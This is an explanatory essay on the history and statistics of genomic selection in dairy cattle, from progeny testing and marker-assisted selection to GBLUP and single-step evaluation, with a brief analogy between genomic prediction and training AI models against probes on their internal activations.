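# Genomic selection in livestock as a precedent for training AI on internal signals

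## From daughters' milk records to DNA predictions

Genomic selection is a method of choosing breeding animals by predicting their genetic merit from their DNA. Dairy cattle breeders adopted it around 2009, and breeders of other livestock followed. Before that, a company had to wait until a bull's daughters were giving milk to know whether he was worth breeding from. Now it can take a small tissue sample from a calf less than a month old, read tens of thousands of positions in its genome, and get a usable prediction. The US national database holds more than 10 million of these DNA profiles, over nine in ten of them from females, according to Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025).

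Breeders thus moved from judging animals by performance to judging them by something inside the animal that predicts performance, and they kept good records while they did it. This interests people who work on artificial intelligence because developers train AI models mostly by judging what the models produce, and some researchers are now experimenting with training on signals read from inside the model. In understanding the cattle case and whether it bears on AI, it matters that breeders still rely on performance records. They fit their DNA predictions to those records and refit them regularly, though they have changed when they consult performance and what they use it for.

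### Judging a bull by his daughters

An animal's phenotype is what a breeder measures on the animal itself, such as milk yield, fertility or survival. It depends on inheritance, but also on feed, weather, disease and luck. The breeder wants to isolate the breeding value, the part of an animal's genetic merit for a trait that it passes on average to its offspring. Heritability is the share of the phenotypic variation in a trait that is due to breeding values.

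Suppose a cow gives 1,000 kg more milk in a year than the rest of her herd, and the heritability of milk yield is 0.3 (both figures are illustrative). With no other information, the best guess at her breeding value is 300 kg above average, because the other 700 kg probably came from things she cannot pass on. A calf gets only half its genes from her, so she should add about 150 kg to a daughter's yield. US evaluators publish this halved figure, measured against a breed average, as the predicted transmitting ability (PTA).

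Bulls give no milk, so this reasoning has nothing to start from. The remedy is progeny testing, which means judging a bull by the recorded performance of his daughters. One daughter reveals little, since half her genes come from her mother and her herd has its own effect. A hundred daughters spread over many herds average most of that away. The usual formula, for n daughters with one record each and a heritability of h², is:

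reliability = n / (n + (4 − h²) / h²)

Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true breeding value, and reliability is the square of accuracy. At a heritability of 0.3, one daughter gives an accuracy of about 0.27 and a hundred give 0.94. At a heritability of 0.05, a hundred daughters give 0.75. In practice, a bull's first daughter-based evaluation has a reliability of 80 to 90%, or an accuracy of roughly 0.9 to 0.95, according to *Designing dairy cattle breeding schemes under genomic selection* (Pryce and Daetwyler, 2011).

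Getting this accuracy took years. *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) lays out the timetable for Canadian Holstein dairy cattle. A breeding company mates elite cows in month 0, and their bull calves are born in month 9. In month 21, when the bulls are a year old, the company makes 500 to 800 test matings to get about 100 recorded daughters. The daughters are born in month 30, become pregnant in month 45 and start giving milk in month 54. They finish their first lactation in month 64, and the company then decides whether to keep or cull the bull, who is by now more than four and a half years old. *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that bulls in the United States were at least five before companies could sell their semen based on progeny-test results.

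Testing bulls this way was also expensive. Schaeffer put the cost at about 50,000 Canadian dollars per bull, which covered housing, feed, semen storage, test matings and payments to farmers for good records. A programme that tested 500 bulls a year and kept 20 therefore spent $25 million a year, or $1.25 million for each bull it returned to service. Companies paid this because frozen semen let one outstanding bull father daughters worldwide and earn several million dollars over a few years.

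Farmers care about more than milk, so breeders combine predicted breeding values for several traits into a selection index, a weighted sum for ranking animals. The main US index, net merit, estimates the lifetime profit, in dollars, from an animal's genes. It includes milk fat and protein, fertility, udder health, longevity and, since 2021, feed efficiency (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022, *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*). Its designers choose the weights and revise them as expected prices change and new traits become measurable. With DNA prediction, breeders still decide what to aim for and still combine the predictions in an index.

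### Why a less accurate prediction can win

Animal breeders reason about all this with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

yearly genetic gain = (intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation) / generation interval

Intensity measures how far the selected animals stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations of the predictions. Keeping the best 20% of candidates gives an intensity of 1.40, the best 5% gives 2.06, and the best 2% gives 2.42. Multiplying by accuracy reduces this figure, because animals that look outstanding on an imperfect prediction are partly just lucky. Multiplying by the genetic standard deviation, which is the spread of true breeding values in the population, converts the result into kilograms or dollars gained per generation. Dividing by the generation interval, which is the average age of parents when their selected offspring are born, gives the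 gain per year.

Take some illustrative figures, with the same intensity of 2.0 for both methods. Progeny testing has an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation interval of 6.5 years. DNA prediction has an accuracy of 0.75 and an interval of 2.5 years. In genetic standard deviations per year:

- progeny testing: 2.0 × 0.9 / 6.5 = 0.28
- DNA prediction: 2.0 × 0.75 / 2.5 = 0.60

Progeny testing yields more progress per generation than DNA prediction, 1.8 standard deviations against 1.5, but less than half as much per year. DNA prediction is less accurate, but it yields faster progress because breeders can use it earlier in an animal's life. On these numbers, it would do so at any accuracy above about 0.35. If breeders had used DNA but kept breeding from animals as old as before, progress would have been slower than with progeny testing, at only 0.23 standard deviations per year (2.0 × 0.75 / 6.5).

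The 2.5 years in the example is close to what breeders later achieved. Cole and Null (2026), in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle after several generations of genomic evaluation*, give the current generation interval for US Holsteins as 2.2 years, which means about seven generations since 2009.

Before DNA testing, breeders could have sped up selection by using young bulls ranked by parent average, the mean of the two parents' breeding values, which is available before birth. Some geneticists argued for this. Pryce and Daetwyler recount a 1983 proposal by Nicholas and Smith to breed quickly within a special herd using embryo transfer, which in theory raised genetic gain by 30%. Few companies took it up, partly because parent averages were much less accurate than progeny tests. Parent average also gives full brothers the same figure, although each inherited a different random half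 of each parent's genes, so a company that ranks on it ends up selecting whole families together.

DNA shows which half of each parent's genes each brother inherited. Wiggans and colleagues report that for young Holstein bulls in August 2011, the reliability of predictions for milk yield was 38.5% from parent average and 72.5% with DNA included (accuracies of about 0.62 and 0.85). The improvement was smaller for the rate of stillbirths among a bull's calves, where reliability rose from about 25% to 31%.

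The breeder's equation treats the genetic standard deviation as fixed, although selection and inbreeding can reduce genetic variation. It also covers only the traits that breeders predict and include in the index.

### From a simulation to a national system

In the 1990s, most researchers hoped to find individual genes with large effects on traits such as milk yield and to select on those. *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* (Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard, 2001) proposed instead to estimate a small effect for every stretch of the genome at once and add up the effects for each animal. Breeders could not yet use the method, and the three geneticists had no suitable cattle data, so they simulated a genome. Their best statistical method predicted the genetic values of offspring without trait records with an accuracy of 0.85, and their worst with 0.32. They concluded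 that selecting on such predictions could greatly speed up genetic gain, especially if breeders also shortened the generation interval.

Reading that many positions in thousands of animals was not yet practical. Hayes later told Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, that the paper "really sat in the cupboard until the technological advance came along".

Schaeffer worked out in 2006 what the method would mean for a breeding company. He took the Canadian progeny-testing scheme, kept its intensities, and replaced the accuracies and intervals with those he expected from DNA. He treated four groups of parents separately, because breeders choose the fathers of future bulls far more strictly than the mothers of ordinary cows. These are the figures in his February 2006 manuscript:

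| Parents | Intensity | Accuracy, progeny testing | Interval (years) | Accuracy, DNA | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |

He calculated yearly gain by multiplying intensity by accuracy in each row, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the intervals. Progeny testing came to 4.68 / 24, or 0.195 standard deviations a year. The DNA scheme came to 4.55 / 6, or 0.758, nearly four times as much. It is less accurate for fathers of bulls and somewhat more accurate for mothers of bulls, but the two numerators are almost equal, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the shorter intervals.

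An interval of one year was too optimistic, since a bull that starts work at one year old won't have calves until nine months later. The version published that August used 1.75 years for the male side, as Pryce and Daetwyler report. That paper, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle*, forecast that genetic gain would double and the cost of proving bulls would fall by 92%. The assumed accuracy came from simulations, and Schaeffer acknowledged in the manuscript that the method was still unproven. National records later showed that genetic gain did double in the United States.

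Breeders lacked a cheap way to read the genome. They needed a chip that reads SNP markers, positions where animals differ by one DNA letter. A company released a chip with about 10,000 cattle markers in 2005, but the markers were too unevenly spread to be much use for prediction. A consortium of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), universities, the breeding industry and the chip maker Illumina then designed a better one with 54,001 markers, which Illumina put on sale in December 2007. The USDA released unofficial DNA-based evaluations for about 730 Holsteins in April 2008, and official ones for Holsteins and Jerseys in January 2009.

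Breeders could move this fast because decades of slow, expensive progeny testing had left them the data they needed to train the new method. The USDA had been collecting milk records from individual cows since 1895 and evaluating bulls by their daughters since 1936, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *U.S. Genetic Milestones*. Cole adds that countries that adopted the method early had stores of frozen semen from bulls with reliable progeny tests. They could take DNA from the semen and match it to results they already had. By December 2007, US researchers had DNA profiles of more than 5,000 progeny-tested Holstein bulls and could use them to try out the new predictions.

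### The refitting cycle

Those bulls formed the first reference population, the group of animals with both DNA and performance data that breeders use to fit the prediction. Fitting it means estimating each marker's effect on each trait. To score a newborn calf, the evaluation centre adds up the effects of the marker variants it carries, then usually combines the total with pedigree and performance records to get the calf's genomic breeding value. Choosing young animals this way, before any of them has performance records, is called preselection.

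Wiggans and colleagues describe a US system that issues official evaluations every month and preliminary ones every week for newly tested animals, so that farmers can decide early which calves to keep. Breeding companies buy young bulls based on these evaluations and sell their semen once the bulls are about a year old. The bulls' daughters later calve and give milk on ordinary farms, where technicians record the yields. These records go to the evaluation centre, which adds the new animals to the reference population and re-estimates the marker effects.

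Breeders cannot skip that last step. Most markers don't affect a trait themselves. They help predict it because they sit near genes that do, and the two tend to be inherited together, an association called linkage disequilibrium. Each time an animal makes eggs or sperm, its chromosomes exchange pieces, which separates some markers from those genes. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that this makes the predictions less accurate and that breeders need new performance data to re-estimate the effect assigned to each marker. The animals in the reference population also have to resemble the ones under evaluation. Pryce and Daetwyler cite simulations in which very fast breeding left only grandfathers and older relatives in the reference population, and reliability dropped. As early as 2006, Schaeffer suggested setting up a group of herds with about 10,000 closely recorded cows and re-estimating the effects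 every year or two.

Performance therefore still counts, but the records come late. On Schaeffer's timetable, a bull's first daughters finish their first lactation when he is about four and a half. With a generation interval of 2.2 years, his first grandsons are born at about the same time. If the DNA prediction overrated him, breeders have already spread his genes through two generations by the time his daughters' full first-lactation records show it. Breeders cannot undo those matings, but they can use the records to correct his evaluation and improve the next round of predictions.

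Each part of this system has a proposed counterpart in AI. DNA corresponds to an AI model's internals, particularly its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Performance corresponds to the model's outputs. The fitted DNA prediction corresponds to a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as dishonesty, from the activations. Training a model to satisfy a probe would then resemble breeding from the animals with the best genomic breeding values, and retraining the probe on newly checked outputs would resemble refitting the marker effects. This is only an analogy so far, and testing it requires knowing where DNA predictions worked in livestock and where they failed, then looking for the same patterns in experiments on AI models.

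## Early experiments with single genetic markers

In the 1990s and early 2000s, breeders tried to use DNA to select animals. They looked for the few genes with the largest effects on a trait and bred from animals that carried the better versions. Geneticists call this marker-assisted selection because breeders usually tracked a gene through a nearby marker and could not read the gene itself. The work led to some discoveries and, in France, to a national programme that covered its costs. But it improved predictions for young animals only slightly, and the reasons help explain why geneticists later stopped trying to identify the genes first.

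### Two schools of genetics

*A short critical history of the application of genomics to animal breeding* (Blasco and Toro, 2014) describes two schools that have coexisted since genetics began. The molecular school, which the paper traces to Mendel, tries to locate the individual factors of inheritance and learn what each does. The statistical school, traced to Galton, measures how closely relatives resemble one another and uses those correlations to improve a population. Progeny testing came from the statistical school, and breeders who used it could raise milk yield for decades without knowing any gene that affected it. The molecular school had little to offer them at first, because until the 1960s the only livestock genes whose inheritance anyone understood were those for blood groups and coat colour.

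By 1990 the gene hunters had a good theoretical case. Blasco and Toro summarise a calculation by Lande and Thompson, who compared selection on genes or markers with selection on an animal's own performance. One performance record predicts breeding value with an accuracy of h, the square root of the heritability. Markers that capture a share p of the genetic variation have an accuracy of √p, provided breeders know the effects exactly. With everything else equal, the response to marker selection, as a multiple of the response to performance selection, is:

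relative response = √p / h

At a heritability of 0.10, breeders who knew every gene (p = 1) would make progress 3.2 times as fast as breeders who selected on performance. If the markers captured only 10% of the genetic variation, the two methods would do equally well. In practice breeders would combine markers with pedigree and performance, so even a small p would help, but the large gains depended on finding genes that together explained most of the variation.

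### Finding genes within bull families

Geneticists in the 1990s could read a few hundred microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between animals. They reused the progeny-test records to learn which of these markers lay near genes for milk traits. *Greatgranddaughter design* (Coppieters, Kvasz and colleagues, 1999) describes the usual method, which Weller and colleagues proposed in 1990.

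The analysis starts with a popular bull that has many progeny-tested sons. At a marker where the bull carries two different variants, about half the sons inherit one variant and half inherit the other. The geneticist compares the milk yield of the two groups' daughters. Each son's figure is an average over many daughters, so the comparison is much less noisy than one between individual cows. If the first group's daughters give clearly more milk, the bull probably has two versions of a milk gene close to that marker and passed on the better version together with the first variant. The geneticist repeats the comparison for every marker, family and trait. A region where the groups clearly differ in a trait is called a quantitative trait locus, or QTL.

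In *Mapping quantitative trait loci controlling milk production by exploiting progeny testing* (1995), Georges, Nielsen and colleagues found regions affecting milk production on five cattle chromosomes and expected them to lead to marker-assisted selection. A later French study looked for links between 169 markers and 24 traits in 1,554 bulls from 14 families. So few markers can cover the genome because a father passes on long stretches of chromosome intact, but this also means the method locates a gene only roughly. Blasco and Toro estimate that a typical region contained 200 to 400 genes.

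### What the French programme gained

France began selecting on these results in 2000. *Implementation of marker-assisted selection in French dairy cattle* (Boichard, Fritz and colleagues, 2002) describes the programme, which involved eight breeding companies and three breeds. The organisers chose 12 regions of the genome that seemed to affect milk, udder health or fertility, and tracked each with two to four markers. They later expanded this to 14 regions and 45 markers. For each young animal, the evaluation centre added the estimated value of its inherited versions of these regions to a pedigree-based estimate for the rest of the genome. The companies continued progeny testing, but used the totals to decide which young bulls to test and which young females to use as mothers of bulls.

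Much of the expense came from animals that were not candidates for selection. Dekkers and van der Werf explain why in *Strategies, limitations and opportunities for marker-assisted selection in livestock*. Suppose a marker has variants M and m, and a nearby gene has a good version and a poor one. One bull may carry M on the same chromosome copy as the good version, so his better offspring tend to inherit M. Another may carry M beside the poor version, so his better offspring tend to inherit m. A third may have two good versions, so the marker doesn't help identify his better offspring. M can therefore appear to have no effect when results are averaged over all families.

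Breeders therefore had to work out the pairing separately in each family, using relatives with both DNA and performance records. Half of the animals whose DNA the French programme read were such relatives, including a candidate's parents, male ancestors and up to 60 uncles. The pairing also weakens over the generations, so breeders needed records from close relatives.

In *Commercial application of marker- and gene-assisted selection in livestock*, Dekkers (2004) classified markers by how widely their pairing with a gene holds. Some tests detect the causal variant directly and work in any family. Other markers are so close to the gene that the pairing holds across a whole population. SNP chips later relied on this association, called linkage disequilibrium. The French markers were too far from their genes for that and were informative only within families. Commercial use was limited when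 Dekkers wrote his review, and still limited when he and van der Werf returned to the subject a few years later.

To measure what the French markers added, Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation by simulation of the efficiency of the French marker-assisted selection program*, took the programme's real pedigrees and marker data and simulated breeding values and performance records on top of them. Because they knew the true simulated values, they could calculate reliability directly. These are their results for young bulls in April 2006:

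| Trait | Reliability, pedigree only | Reliability, with markers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.313 | 0.361 | 0.048 |
| Fat yield | 0.310 | 0.373 | 0.063 |
| Protein yield | 0.303 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| Fat content | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.111 |
| Protein content | 0.342 | 0.418 | 0.076 |

For milk yield, accuracy rose from about 0.56 to 0.60, a much smaller improvement than US evaluators later got from tens of thousands of markers.

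*Correlations of marker-assisted breeding values with progeny-test breeding values* (Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues, 2008) compared the breeding values of 899 Holstein bulls, calculated from the data available in April 2004, with their daughters' results in 2007. Including the markers raised the correlation by 0.043 on average, close to the average of about 0.036 over the five milk traits that the simulation had predicted for 2004. The improvement was 0.103 for fat percentage and only 0.001 for protein yield.

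The people who ran the French programme called its efficiency "rather limited" in *Genomic selection in French dairy cattle* (Boichard, Guillaume and colleagues, 2010). After seven years and more than 70,000 animals, the programme let companies send 15% fewer bulls to progeny testing, which was enough to make a profit. The same percentage cut would save $3.75 million a year in the Canadian programme that Schaeffer costed, before subtracting the cost of the DNA work.

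Forecasts for other programmes were similar. Dekkers and van der Werf expected at best perhaps 10% more genetic gain in a conventional breeding programme, unless its profits depended mainly on traits that are hard to measure. They also warned that studies of one trait at a time overstate the benefit. When breeders select on an index of several traits, better information about carcass quality, for example, mostly shifts progress towards carcass quality and away from growth or milk.

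### Small effects and the winner's curse

Milk yield and most other traits that farmers care about depend on many genes, probably thousands, nearly all with small effects. A mapping study involves hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so geneticists set a strict significance threshold to limit false positives. This threshold also excludes most of the real effects. The effects that pass tend to be overestimated, a bias called the winner's curse, because a small effect usually passes only when chance inflates its estimate.

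Suppose there are 100 regions, and each one truly makes a difference of 40 kg of milk between the two groups of sons. Chance adds an error to each estimate, with a standard deviation of 40 kg. The geneticist accepts a region only if its estimated difference is above 100 kg. On average:

- About 7 of the 100 regions pass, and the geneticist discards the other 93.
- The regions that pass have an average estimate of 118 kg, nearly three times the true 40 kg.
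- Together, the seven appear to be worth about 820 kg. They are really worth 280 kg, out of a total of 4,000 kg for all 100 regions.

A breeder who relied on this study would give seven regions almost three times the correct weight and ignore the rest. But a region with a true difference of 200 kg would pass 99% of the time, and its average estimate would be about right. The method works well for large effects, but few traits have many of them.

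In France, most of the regions detected in the first mapping study were each estimated to explain 8 to 20% of the genetic variation in a trait. When the French team later repeated the search with about 3,200 bulls and the new SNP chip, four-fifths of the regions explained between 1.5 and 6%, most commonly about 3%. Part of the drop is due to the larger study picking up weak regions that the first one had missed, so the two sets of figures don't measure the winner's curse exactly. But Boichard and colleagues describe the new values as much lower than the original estimates.

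### DGAT1 and milk fat

The best-known success of gene mapping in dairy cattle avoided these problems because the effect was so large. Several groups had found a region near one end of chromosome 14 that strongly affected the fat content of milk. Grisart, Coppieters and colleagues searched that region and found the gene DGAT1 (*Positional Candidate Cloning of a QTL in Dairy Cattle*, 2002). It codes for an enzyme that carries out the last step in making triglycerides, which make up 98% of the fat in milk. Mice without the gene cannot produce milk.

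The researchers sequenced the gene in a few bulls and their offspring and found a variant that replaces the amino acid lysine with alanine at one position in the enzyme. They then tested it in 1,818 Dutch bulls. For each copy of the lysine version that a bull carried, his daughters produced on average 5.2 kg more fat, but 158 kg less milk and 2.8 kg less protein. This variant accounted for 64% of the genetic variation in fat percentage. It also had clear effects in 529 New Zealand cows.

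Knowing the causal variant solved the problem of pairings that differ between families, and it made testing cheaper. But the discovery was of little use to breeders in the Netherlands and New Zealand, where the researchers tested it. Under those countries' selection indexes at the time, the gain in fat and the losses in milk and protein roughly cancelled out, so neither version was worth much more than the other. Grisart and colleagues suggest that this may be why both versions were still common. It also suggests a wider difficulty in finding useful genes, because ordinary selection would probably have already spread any version that greatly increased profit. Blasco and Toro similarly note that selected populations usually no longer vary at genes with large effects.

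Grisart and colleagues warned that other genes would be harder to find, because DGAT1 combined a large effect, a single mutation and an obvious candidate gene. By 2014 geneticists had reported more than 9,000 QTLs in pigs, but according to Blasco and Toro they had firmly established the causal mutation for fewer than a dozen. They had still not established the mutation behind the first QTL reported in livestock, a region affecting fatness in pigs that was identified in 1994. Breeders did make good use of tests for a few genes with large effects, such as the halothane gene, which makes some pigs dangerously sensitive to stress, and the Booroola gene, which increases litter size in sheep.

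### From finding genes to predicting merit

The SNP chip let geneticists read enough markers to try the whole-genome method that Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard had proposed in 2001, but the French team did not adopt it straight away. Boichard and colleagues recall that their experience had led them to trust marker-assisted selection more. In 2008 they rebuilt their programme around the chip, but still selected on 20 to 40 significant regions per trait.

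Boichard and colleagues argued that if geneticists locate a gene precisely, they can follow it through a short haplotype, a stretch of neighbouring variants inherited together, which should remain informative for generations without new performance records. A prediction spread over thousands of markers may rely on some that are far from any relevant gene, so they expected it to work well for close relatives of the reference animals and less well for more distant ones. Knowledge of the genes might also carry over from one breed to another, although at most a third of the regions they found appeared in more than one breed.

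The French geneticists' own results then gave them a reason to relax the significance threshold. When they lowered it enough to admit 200 to 300 regions per trait, they let in more false positives, but the regions also captured much more of the genetic variation, and predictions improved considerably. Predictions were best with about 200 regions, and adding more did not improve them. The French evaluation still emphasized known regions. Croiseau, Hoze and colleagues (2011), in *Description of the French genomic Marker Assisted by Selection program*, reported that in Holsteins it predicted better than the other genomic methods they had tried. Information about genes could thus still improve predictions, as long as geneticists did not discard everything that fell short of significance.

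Whole-genome prediction drops the threshold and uses all the markers at once. Dekkers and van der Werf had already argued that a well-run breeding programme doesn't need to know the causal mutations, since markers close to them predict merit well enough, and that breeders might make more progress by selecting on such markers immediately than by spending years looking for the mutations. The two schools came to work closely together, with molecular geneticists supplying the markers and statisticians the methods for using them. They now judged a set of markers mainly by how well it predicted the merit of animals left out of the fitting, even if nobody could name the genes responsible.

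## Statistical theory: predicting breeding value without knowing the genes

The SNP chip read about ten times as many markers as there were bulls in the first US reference population. If geneticists use every marker at once, infinitely many sets of marker effects will therefore fit the bulls' records perfectly, and most of them will predict the next generation badly. Geneticists solve this by adding an assumption about how large the effects are likely to be.

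### Fitting all the markers together

The usual model is:

y = Xb + Zu + e

Here y is the list of performance records. The vector b holds the effects of known circumstances, such as herd, year and age at calving, and X shows which circumstances apply to which record. Z has a row for each animal and a column for each marker. Each entry is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) the animal carries of one of the marker's two variants, minus the population average. The vector u holds the unknown marker effects, and e is everything left over, such as luck and measurement error.

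Ordinary regression picks the effects that minimise the squared errors. Geneticists instead treat the marker effects as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, which means minimising:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared marker effects

The constant λ is the variance of e divided by the variance of a marker effect. The second term penalises large effects, so a marker gets a large estimate only when the records strongly support one. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the method best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP. BLUP gives a single answer no matter how many markers the chip reads.

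In the earlier illustration, each of 100 regions has a true effect of 40 kg of milk and an estimation error of 40 kg. Because effects and errors are equally large, shrinkage halves every estimate. A region with a lucky estimate of 118 kg counts for 59 kg, and the 93 regions that missed the significance threshold stay in the prediction. If animals inherit the regions independently, a prediction from all 100 has an accuracy of 0.71, compared with about 0.26 for a prediction from only the seven that passed. The ranking of animals improves because the geneticist keeps the 93 regions. Halving every estimate doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the predicted differences between animals realistic.

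Meuwissen and colleagues found much the same in their 2001 simulation. Their worst method, ordinary regression on only the largest effects, had an accuracy of 0.32. BLUP reached 0.73, even though it treated every stretch of the genome as equally important, which was far from true in the simulated data.

Their best result, 0.85, came from Bayesian methods, which relax that assumption. BLUP suits a trait with thousands of small effects, but it shrinks the estimated effect of a gene like DGAT1 too much. In BayesA, each marker's effect has its own variance, so a large effect can be shrunk much less. BayesB adds the assumption that many markers have no effect at all. BayesR, a later version, sorts markers into four classes, one with no effect and three whose effects have a variance of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the total genetic variance. It estimates the share of markers in each class along with the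 effects, by drawing many thousands of plausible solutions and averaging them. For most milk traits in real cattle, the Bayesian methods and BLUP give similar accuracies.

### The same prediction from shared DNA

Geneticists can also get the BLUP prediction without estimating any marker effects. An animal's breeding value in this model is the sum of its marker effects, so two animals with similar rows in Z should have similar breeding values. The genomic relationship matrix records the similarity of every pair:

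G = ZZ′ / (2 Σ p(1 − p))

Z′ is Z with its rows and columns swapped, p is the frequency of the counted variant at each marker, and the sum runs over all markers. The divisor puts G on the same scale as relationships calculated from a pedigree. In *Opportunities and computational challenges in large-scale whole-genome sequencing data analysis*, Ben Zaabza, Ferdosi and colleagues (2025) credit VanRaden with introducing this approach in 2008. Evaluation centres already used BLUP with pedigree relationships. VanRaden replaced those relationships with G, so the centres could keep most of their existing system. Geneticists call the result genomic BLUP, or GBLUP.

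The predicted breeding value of a calf is then:

ĝ = c′ (G + λI)⁻¹ (y − μ)

The vector c lists the calf's relationship to each reference animal, I is the identity matrix, μ is the average record, and λ is now the residual variance divided by the genetic variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the reference animals' records, with more weight on those that share more DNA with the calf.

Suppose the reference population is two half-brothers of the calf, with progeny-test results of +400 kg and −200 kg and a reliability of 0.8, which makes λ 0.25. Based on pedigree, each bull has a relationship of 0.25 to the calf and to the other bull, and the formula gives the calf +33 kg. If DNA shows that the calf is more closely related to the better bull (0.30) than to the worse one (0.20), the prediction rises to +63 kg. Real evaluations do the same calculation with thousands or millions of animals.

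### Joining animals with and without DNA data

Most animals with performance records have no DNA profile. Ben Zaabza and colleagues report that beef cattle breeders have usually tested only 5 to 15% of the animals in the pedigree. The first national systems therefore calculated ordinary breeding values from all the performance records, then used those of the DNA-tested bulls as data for fitting the markers, and finally blended the results with pedigree predictions.

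Single-step evaluation fits everything together. It uses a combined relationship matrix, H, whose inverse is simple to write. *Improving Breeding Value Reliability with Genomic Data in Breeding Groups of Charolais* gives the standard form:

H⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + (G⁻¹ − A₂₂⁻¹, for the DNA-tested animals only)

The matrix A contains the pedigree relationships of all animals, and A₂₂ is the part of A that covers the DNA-tested ones. The formula starts from A and replaces the tested animals' pedigree relationships with those shown by their DNA. This also improves the estimated relationships among their untested relatives. For example, if DNA shows that two bulls are more alike than their pedigree suggests, the evaluation also treats their untested daughters as more alike.

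Aguilar (2010) applied the single-step method to the final score of US Holsteins, a human classifier's overall mark for a cow's build. The data included scores for 6.2 million cows since 1955 but DNA profiles for only 6,508 bulls. The predictions were about as accurate as those from the multi-step method. Lourenco, Legarra and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Step Genomic Evaluations from Theory to Practice*, describe the single-step approach as standard in livestock breeding.

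### Kinship and linkage

In 2007 Habier, Fernando and Dekkers showed that the markers used in genomic prediction also reveal which animals are related. A prediction can therefore be accurate partly because the markers show that a calf comes from a good family, even if the genes that make the family good have not been located. Geneticists had first thought that genomic predictions worked only through linkage disequilibrium, the statistical association between markers and nearby genes.

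In *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013) measured each contribution by simulation. Their simulated dairy population had a reference set of 1,001 animals, including seven half-siblings of each candidate, and a trait with a heritability of 0.5. They isolated kinship by putting the markers on different chromosomes from the genes, so that no marker could serve as a proxy for a gene. They isolated linkage disequilibrium by predicting the breeding values of animals unrelated to the reference set.

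| What the prediction could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pedigree, no DNA | 0.35 |
| Kinship seen through markers | 0.22 |
| Linkage disequilibrium | 0.47 |
| All the information in the markers | 0.56 |

Markers with no physical connection to the genes still predicted merit, though less well than an ordinary pedigree. Accuracy was higher for candidates with relatives in the reference set than for unrelated ones, by 0.21 when the set had 98 animals and by 0.05 when it had 1,995. In small reference sets, predictions for half-siblings had a correlation of 0.81, so a breeder who used them would mostly have been choosing between families. The correlation fell to 0.37 in the largest set.

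These contributions last for different lengths of time, which is the main reason accuracy falls if nobody refits the prediction. Kinship fades quickly, since a calf shares half its DNA with a parent in the reference population but on average only an eighth with a great-grandparent. The long stretches of chromosome that a family shares also break up as chromosomes exchange pieces. If a marker and a gene separate in a fraction c of transmissions, the share of their association left after t generations of random mating is (1 − c)^t. US Holsteins have had about seven generations since 2009, which would leave 48% of the association at c = 0.10 and 93% at c = 0.01.

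Habier and colleagues observed this difference in simulated corn families. Without refitting the model, the accuracy that came from linkage disequilibrium across the whole population held steady into the next generation. Within-family accuracy that came only from stretches of DNA shared by relatives fell by 0.17, and accuracy from all sources together fell by 0.11. Selection reduces accuracy further by changing how common the useful variants are.

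### How many records a prediction needs

A short formula gives a rough idea of how accurate a prediction will be:

r = √( N h² / (N h² + Me) )

N is the number of reference animals with one record each, h² is the heritability, and Me is the effective number of independently inherited chromosome segments. *Empirical and deterministic accuracies of across-population genomic prediction* derives the formula by assuming that all segments matter equally, so each explains 1/Me of the genetic variance. With N records, the error variance of a segment's estimated effect is about the phenotypic variance divided by N. Accuracy is the square root of the ratio of the true variance to the sum of the true and error variances, and dividing through by the phenotypic variance gives the formula. The same rule produced the 0.71 in the example with 100 regions.

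Me is much smaller than the number of markers because animals within a breed descend from few ancestors and share long segments. Pocrnic, Lourenco and colleagues (2016), in *Dimensionality of genomic information*, estimated the number of independent dimensions in G. They needed about 14,000 to account for 98% of the variation in Holsteins, 10,600 in Angus beef cattle and 4,100 in pigs. With Me at 15,000, a reasonable round figure for Holsteins, the formula gives these accuracies:

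| Heritability | 10,000 records | 100,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (such as milk yield) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 (such as some fertility traits) | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Predicting a trait with a heritability of 0.03 takes nearly 12 times as many records as predicting one with a heritability of 0.35 to the same accuracy. *A Function Accounting for Training Set Size and Marker Density* explains that when the reference animals are progeny-tested bulls, the reliability of their breeding values replaces heritability. At a reliability of 0.85, one bull provides as much information as about 2.4 cows with single records for a trait with a heritability of 0.35.

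The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The segments are independent, and each explains the same small share of the genetic variance.
- Gene effects simply add up.
- The markers capture all the genetic variance.
- The candidates come from the same population as the reference animals, and the formula ignores any extra accuracy from close relatives.

Real data violate all of these assumptions to some degree. *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions* (Dekkers, Su and Cheng, 2021) corrects for the markers by estimating the share of variance they capture as M / (M + Me), where M is the number of markers. For 54,001 markers and an Me of 15,000, this limits the accuracy from DNA to about 0.88, so reaching the 0.98 in the table would require pedigree information or a denser chip. Accuracy can also differ between traits with the same heritability. Habier and colleagues cite results from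 German Holsteins in which linkage disequilibrium predicted fat yield and protein yield with very different accuracy.

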